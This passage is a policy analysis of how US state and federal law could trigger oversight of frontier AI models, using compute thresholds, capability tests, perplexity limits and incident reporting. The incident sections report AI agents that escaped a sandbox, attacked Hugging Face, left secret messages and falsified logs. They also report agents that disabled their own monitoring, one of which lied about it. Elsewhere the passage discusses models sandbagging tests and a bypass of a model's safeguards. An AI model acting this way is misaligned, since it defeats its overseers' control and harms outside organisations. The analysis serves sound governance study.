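The research trigger handles the rich laboratory much better and distillation by a large developer somewhat better. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to deal with artificial subsidiaries under existing doctrines such as piercing the corporate veil, which lets a court disregard the legal separation between companies. They think such schemes would be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. That is plausible, but an affiliate clause like New York's would be quicker than a lawsuit.

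Spending isn't a perfectly fixed measure either. The sample clause counts research whose "express or foreseeable aim" is broad reasoning comparable to a typical person's, so someone has to judge what the research was for. A company that makes its own chips may also spend less than a rival that rents the same computing power. SB 1047 avoided this second difficulty by using market prices.

The startup case is the most serious failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. They still consider the approach necessary because the most advanced companies would pose risks of their own. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, since strictly limiting who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty. Their case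 therefore depends on how long the worst dangers remain concentrated in a few companies, and cheap distillation shortens that period.

Other ways to define coverage might catch the startup. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the state of the art. This definition would include a capable student model however its developer made it, but developers can also manipulate tests. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating uses and impacts, and relying on technical proxies sparingly. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can do little about a danger that arises in training, such as a model's tendency to deceive them.

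### When the proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines laws that rely on a poor proxy for what lawmakers care about. For example, in 1992 the US Congress required royalties on digital music recorders because it expected digital tape to become popular, but the law was obsolete within six years. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded music stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the device because it copied music only from hard drives. The judges recognized that any manufacturer could avoid the law by passing music through a computer, but they followed the text.

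The Soviet Union exploited a gap more deliberately. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", but a Soviet missile system complied because its missiles followed an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban such systems too.

American export controls on supercomputers failed in a way that resembles the problem of combined models. The limit rose from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, which no limit on a single machine could prevent.

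Closing a gap with broad wording has risks too. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. The article recommends frequent reviews and a statement of purpose to guide the courts, though it finds little evidence on how well such statements work. A statement of purpose could help a judge decide whether an unusual form of training is a "material modification", but it is unlikely to let the judge apply a threshold of 10^26 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25.

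### How companies behave at a legal line

Economists can often detect avoidance of a size limit by looking for an unusual cluster of firms just below it. With only five to ten frontier developers, this method would reveal almost nothing, but a regulator could examine each company's records instead.

The closest example from the AI industry involves chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the department banned those too, in a rule that took effect less than a week after its announcement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit again, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

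Nvidia's response shows that a leading company will design a product around a limit when a large market is at stake. It does not show how many others would, and the incentives under the state laws are much weaker. A developer that crosses 10^26 takes on paperwork and risks modest fines, while one that trains a weaker model to avoid this may lose customers to its rivals. A threshold that could block a release would give developers a far stronger reason to stay below it. Developers would also be harder to catch than Nvidia, because officials can test a chip sold on the open market, but developers hold most of the evidence about their training runs. The Commerce Department could also rewrite its own rule, whereas the states would probably need new legislation to change theirs.

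### Working a standard

If a company facing a discretionary standard can persuade the official, it can stay below the line without redesigning anything. It can lobby for lenient guidance, present its most reassuring tests, or avoid looking for evidence of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing them. Companies can also keep asking for more proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the necessary evidence harder to gather, since regulation itself would produce some of it.

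Vague laws also make favoritism easier. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization", which prosecutors at times applied to people who had broken a website's terms of service or used a work computer for personal reasons. An appeals court rejected this broad reading, warning that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement." Frontier developers are few, but an official could still act against one and excuse another, and both decisions might look reasonable because no two models are alike. A compute threshold applies equally to two developers at 2 × 10^26, whatever their political connections. Companies can lobby over the number too, but their competitors can read the result in the statute.

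## Can a test result serve as a legal trigger?

A test of what a model can do measures danger more directly than the size of its training run or its developer's revenue does. Lawmakers worried about cyberattacks can have someone check whether the model can carry one out. They now have more reason to want such a measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If Anthropic's figure includes everything the state laws count, they fall below the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois, however well they do on a hacking test. Forecasts that a few dozen models would exceed the threshold by now may also be too high.

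A model's ability is harder to write into law than compute. Someone has to choose the test, how much effort goes into it, the score that triggers the law and who does the testing. Each choice can change the result for the same model.

### Effort and aging

Effort matters because a model can fail a task many times and still be able to do it. If a model breaks into a test system in 2 percent of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will almost certainly record a failure. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

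1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The second test is more informative because a real attacker can also try 100 times, but it costs far more to run. Extra computing power can raise scores too. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. A law that applied to models scoring at least 80 percent would have covered this model only if it was tested with the extra computing.

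Tests also become too easy. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, when the exam appeared in 2020. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

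A 2020 law with a pass mark of 80 percent would have covered no model at first and the leading ones about three years later. Whether this is a fault depends on why lawmakers chose 80 percent. If that score on a hacking test meant that a novice could use the model to shut down a hospital, the law should cover every model that reaches it. If lawmakers chose it because only the two best models had reached it, the trigger would have gone out of date, much as a compute threshold does.

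### Thresholds that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 leaves all these choices to the large developers, whose published frameworks the state then enforces.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

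The year 2021 is the only number in this threshold. Someone has to judge what counts as meaningful help, a basic background and a sufficient safeguard. An experiment would help but might not settle the matter. Suppose OpenAI gave 200 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the dangerous work, and let half use the model. If 20 of the 100 without the model succeeded and 29 of the 100 with it did, the difference would be 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3 to +21. That result would be consistent with both no help and a doubling of the success rate. A larger study would narrow the range, but OpenAI would still have to decide how large a difference is "meaningful".

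When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, in July 2025, it chose as a precaution to treat the model as High capability in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A less cautious company could have decided from the same evidence that the model was not High.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group advises the company's leadership, which decides whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it explains the change. The state is therefore enforcing a discretionary standard that the company wrote, applies to itself and can rewrite. But this lets the people who know the model best replace an outdated test within weeks, while a legislature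 might take a year.

### A benchmark that only officials can see

The federal government has taken nearly the opposite approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires federal agencies to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models with a test they choose, and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies include the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks. The order keeps the benchmarking process classified.

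The order does not make clear how much discretion officials have once the threshold is set. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then immediately assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Two law firms, Wilson Sonsini (in its WSGR Data Advisor) and Ropes & Gray, take this to mean that the director also decides whether each model qualifies. If so, a high score is only evidence for the director's discretionary decision. On a narrower reading, the director only sets the threshold, and a model's score determines whether it qualifies. The order would then contain a fixed trigger that the public can't see.

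A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners, but none of this is required. The order may not be read to authorize a mandatory license or permit, so the designation triggers coverage under a voluntary program.

However, a developer can't refuse the designation itself. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The designation could also have consequences outside the program. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers consider a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, which the government used against a model that same month. Ropes & Gray warns that if most developers join, those that stay out may face informal pressure,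 and the voluntary process may become the expected standard of care.

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to build all this. A White House official said they had completed the voluntary framework on time. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on August 12 that the administration had not published the framework, identified the models it was likely to cover or explained when testing would begin. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but both the benchmark and the threshold remained classified.

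Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models on published questions and a detailed hacking test might help hackers. But a secret threshold loses the main advantage of a fixed trigger, which is that people can tell in advance whether the rule applies to them. Developers may not know whether a model will qualify, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order sets no deadline for answering a developer's question. Independent comparison may also be getting harder. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its civilian testing center, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

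### A single number for every developer

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure that companies could share openly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

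where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score less than 0.8, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its models went from giving the correct token a typical probability of about 37 percent to at least 45 percent.

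Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specified milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could turn one into an intervention trigger. A measurement would determine when development had to stop, but someone would probably have to use judgment to decide whether the milestone had been reached and development could resume.

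Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be. He expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. Developers may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, found that OpenAI's score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. If a legislature took a year to set the limit, developers might already have passed it.

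Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company's software divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, and the logarithms add up to 90 for each. If one company's software divides the page into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, the models score 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second falls in Pachocki's range. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. A law could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same texts. OpenAI's published scores come from its own code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

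More seriously, perplexity leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a December 4 reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool but pointed out that it describes only the pre-trained model and does not capture later reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

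| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A low score is therefore a fairly good reason for a law to cover a model, but a high score is a poor reason to exempt one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, but he still thinks the measure is useful for tracking progress.

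Kaplan also objected that a limit on perplexity would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with alignment (keeping a model to the aims its developer intended), as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Developers could also spend the pause finding better training methods, then progress very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken.

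Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. He studied 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its log-perplexity, corrected for tokens. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore have preserved about half the progress (range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading closed models. It probably underestimates how much they would still improve, since companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

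Developers could also game the limit with a very simple trick. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such a model would be far from any perplexity limit and might still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use this example to argue that the limit would need technical auditors who read the training code and data. The auditors might also have to train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party applied it, because companies could improve the standard over time and even a temporary delay would give more time for safety work. An incomplete limit can indeed be useful, but it is no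 longer a purely fixed trigger once auditors have to decide whether an unusual training method is a trick or an honest improvement.

Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A score such as Epoch's would fix the reinforcement learning problem, but it has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If the legal line were 155, nobody could say with confidence which side the model was on. The width of that range equals about five months of progress at the rate of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites for the leading models.

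The law would also have to specify whose version of the index to use, because otherwise a company could choose the version that gave the result it wanted. Anthropic adapted its version from Epoch AI's and added hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

### Low scores that may not be real

A model may do worse on a test than it could, or behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve, and he expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

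If a model scores near the legal threshold, even a small drop could exempt it. Suppose a law covers models that complete at least 15 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, and a model completes 18 percent when the tasks look like ordinary work but only 12 percent when they look like a test. The law would then exempt the model because of how the tester presented the tasks.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model brief extra training, which could also help here by bringing out an ability that an ordinary test had missed. A higher score would show that the first result was too low, but if the score didn't rise, the model might still have abilities the auditors hadn't found.

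Outsiders can't run such checks on a model that a company keeps to itself. Faisal reports that Kaplan would therefore place independent auditors inside AI companies to verify their measurements. These auditors could find out whether the testers gave a model enough attempts or stopped early, which a published summary might not reveal.

### What a court could check

Perplexity would be the easiest of these results for a court to check. An expert with the model, the text and the scoring program could repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same number. The court would still need proof that the company had handed over the right model and had not trained it on the test text, but it would not have to decide what the number meant for public safety.

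A court could check whether a company ran the tests its framework promised, with the promised number of attempts, and whether its leaders reviewed the results before release. In Illinois, independent auditors will start reviewing records of these steps in 2028. A judge would find it harder to overrule a company's view that its model gave novices no "meaningful" help. Courts interpret words like this with the help of expert witnesses, but if the framework leaves the decision to the company's leaders, the state may have to show that they decided in bad faith or ignored their own procedure.

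The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer might still be able to sue under another law if a designation led to a binding restriction. A judge could examine the classified evidence in private, but the developer would struggle to challenge a score without knowing the questions or the pass mark.

It is also much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a test system, that proves it can, whatever the tester expected and however many attempts it took. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester gave up too early, or that the model held back. A legislature can therefore impose duties on the basis of a high score with some confidence, but it should require much more evidence before removing them on the basis of a low one. This is a problem for the EU's rebuttable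 presumption, because low test scores are the obvious evidence for a developer to offer in rebuttal.

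## Can a reported incident serve as a legal trigger?

An incident is better evidence of a model's capabilities than a test, because it shows what the model has already done. All three state laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. A report requires state officials to review the event, but it does not let them restrict the model, so it is not an intervention trigger.

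### Four kinds of incident

The definition covers four kinds of event. The model weights mentioned in the first row of the table are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Kind of incident | Matters of fact | Matters of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or changing or removing them | That it happened, and that someone died or was injured | Whether the injury "results" from it |
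| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The number of deaths and serious injuries, and (roughly) the property damage | Whether the risk was "foreseeable and material", and whether the model "materially" contributed |
| Loss of control | That someone died or was injured | What "loss of control" means, and whether it caused the injury |
| Deception of the developer | What the model did and what it reported | Whether it meant to "subvert" controls or monitoring, and whether this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

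Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model is not reportable by itself. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's most capable model, the developer would not have to file an incident report until the theft led to someone's death or injury. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* summarizes the rule in a heading as "no harm, no need to report". The law's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that also counts thefts resulting in damage to or loss of property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, not what the company must report.

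The second category seems to require harm on the full statutory scale, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk of 51 deaths has not really "materialized" when three people die, though one could also read the category to include smaller harms from a danger that might have become catastrophic. Loss of control has a much lower threshold of a single injury, but the injury must be bodily. A model that escaped its developer and did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers, without hurting anyone, would fall outside both categories.

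Deception is the only category that requires no harm, so it is the only one that can provide an early warning. It also depends most on judgment. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The event must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the laws do not specify a baseline. A developer whose risk assessment already stated that the model sometimes deceives people could argue that another example shows no material increase in risk.

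### When the clock starts

The deadlines are fixed, but when they start is less certain. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
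| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Officials may forward the report to | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, and they must consider the attorney general | Same as California |

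Suppose a developer's investigators have enough evidence by June 5 to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but its safety committee does not reach a conclusion until June 25. In Illinois the report is due on June 8. New York's law joins the two events with "or", so the report is due on June 8 if the earlier event starts the clock, but a developer could argue for June 28. In California the report is due on June 20 if the company "discovered" the incident when the evidence came in, or on July 10 if it did so when the committee decided.

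The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves have a model's weights and are preparing an attack with them, the danger may be imminent, but the theft has not injured anyone yet. Unless the model also deceived its developer, these laws do not require the developer to warn anyone.

None of the reporting deadlines starts until the developer notices a possible incident. At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that the company had rechecked 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organizations during tests. Anthropic might have missed all three if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted it to look. Morrison Foerster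 advises developers to build detection processes that can meet the new deadlines, but the reporting sections do not require developers to search for incidents.

Officials then receive a brief report. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, at least in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may, but need not, send an amended report if it learns more. Officials cannot demand logs or inspect the model under the reporting provisions, although New York's office could require more information by rule. The agency can pass the report on to someone with more power. In Illinois, the attorney general receives it at the same time as the agency.

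### The incidents of 2026

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, so whether any of that year's incidents was reportable to a state depends on its terms. The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board during an internal test, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

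Based on the public facts, Snow was right about three of the four categories. The agents apparently injured nobody and came nowhere near the catastrophic threshold. The remaining category, deception, is harder to dismiss because a review by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity records. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

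The remaining question is whether the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had just escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. That is at least some evidence, since the definition of catastrophic risk names both dangers. On the other hand, an attack that stole test answers may be weak evidence about the chance of a billion-dollar disaster. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not oblige AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents, but that statement does not address deception. The METR and Redwood review appeared in late August, after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the falsified records. On balance, a report was arguably due.

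Even then, the deadline would have been uncertain. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and Hugging Face had stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected that intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, since SB 53 accepts reports from the public, but at first it did not know whose models had attacked it.

If the models in Anthropic's three cases were among the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they were not frontier models, and SB 53 only encouraged Anthropic to report the cases. An incident trigger that depends on a coverage trigger has the same gaps.

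By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*). OpenAI described the behavior in six such reports as "unexpected or concerning" (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*), which covers far more than the legal definition does. If none of the 19 cases injured anyone, the law required a report only for those in which a model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. To identify those, someone would have to review each case, and would need OpenAI's internal records for most of them. Publishing a case months later would not have met the 15-day deadline, and any reports OpenAI filed with the state are confidential.

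*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 probably did not require a report, because unauthorized access to health data, though a serious breach of privacy, isn't a bodily injury, and the public account does not establish whether the agent deceived OpenAI. A report might not have helped Australia, because California's list of bodies that may receive a forwarded report does not include foreign governments. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", might allow forwarding to foreign governments from 2027.

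The two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 fit the deception category best. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), the agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. The case without the denial probably does not qualify, because an agent that openly does what it thinks is allowed has weakened monitoring without using a deceptive technique. The case with the denial comes closer to qualifying. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the deception came after the monitoring was already weaker and therefore did not "subvert" it, while the state could reply that the lie helped to keep it weak.

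Whether the denial showed a materially increased catastrophic risk depends on why the agent lied. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The public facts don't settle whether a report was due, but they expose a flaw in the definition. A developer that doesn't understand an event can honestly say that the event hasn't demonstrated anything, even though that is when a report would be most useful to officials.

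New York and Illinois will apply the same definition from January 2027, so their shorter deadlines would not have made any of these events reportable. New York's original bill might have made some of them reportable. According to the National Law Review, its list of safety incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. An incident did not have to injure anyone first, although the bill required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would still have called for judgment.

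### What a developer gains by reporting

The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and it has the evidence. ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

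Illinois's independent audits will be of limited help in finding incidents that a company should have reported but didn't. The audits cover the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, while incident reporting is in a separate section. An auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, because the company must describe this in its framework and follow it. But the auditor is not required to look for unreported incidents.

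A developer also has reasons not to report an incident. None of the three laws protects a company from having officials use its report against it, and a report that an agent broke into someone else's computers may be evidence in a lawsuit. These reasons would become much stronger if a report automatically restricted the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for silence is at most $100,000. If every report led to a 30-day suspension of a product that earns $10 million a day, reporting would cost $300 million, and the fine would have to exceed $3 billion before silence became more expensive. This calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if a concealed incident is discovered, which may be a better deterrent than the fine.

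Developers have disclosed much that the law apparently did not require. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI even asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. A company that discloses its accidents looks worse than a rival that hides them, so it has an interest in a duty that applies to both. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and KQED warned that other developers may also have had them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and say California will need to ensure that enough information about them reaches the government.

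### How aviation reports its near misses

Most of the state definition applies only after someone has been hurt. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a broader concept that includes events that could have caused harm. American aviation reporting has also covered such events for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, requires aircraft operators to notify it immediately of accidents and of a list of serious incidents. The list includes a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays, and damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft. The state AI laws set their property damage threshold at $1 billion, 40,000 times as high.

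Most items on the aviation list are matters of fact. A pilot does not have to decide whether a fire materially increased the risk of a crash, because the board decided in advance that fires must be reported. Regulators could write a similar list for AI: a model gains access to another organization's systems without permission, someone copies a model's weights without authorization, or an agent turns off a monitor. Such a list would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach, Anthropic's three cases and probably both monitoring cases. It would also produce reports of trivial events, but three cases in 141,000 logs would not overwhelm an agency, even if every developer had ten times as many.

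Aviation deals with the fear of punishment through a second, voluntary system. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot filed a report within 10 days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. In recent years the system has received around 100,000 reports a year. Illinois, by contrast, sends incident reports directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company.

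AI regulators could not copy this system exactly. One pilot among hundreds of thousands can stay anonymous, but there are only five to ten frontier developers, so rivals and journalists could often guess which company a report described. A waiver would also be worth more to a large company than to a pilot, and might excuse carelessness that deserves a penalty. It would be closer to the aviation model to have individual engineers report confidentially to a body that cannot fine their employer. California protects some employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger.

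Even in aviation, a report alone does not ground an aircraft. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type until operators had inspected them. The incident was a matter of fact, but an official had to judge that other aircraft might have the same defect, and the FAA already had the legal power to act on that judgment. A state agency that received an equally alarming report about an AI model could only forward it.

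## What happened when the US government stopped a model without a fixed trigger?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take a frontier model away from its users, which no state agency could have done. The department used export control law, which regulates what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Officials judged that two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were too likely to end up serving foreign military intelligence. The order did not depend on a compute figure, a test score or a reported incident. The controls lasted 18 days.

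### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with automated filters that block requests that look like hacking. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

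Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

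The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating the two models, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

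Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The letter did give a general reason. Reuters saw a copy in which Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

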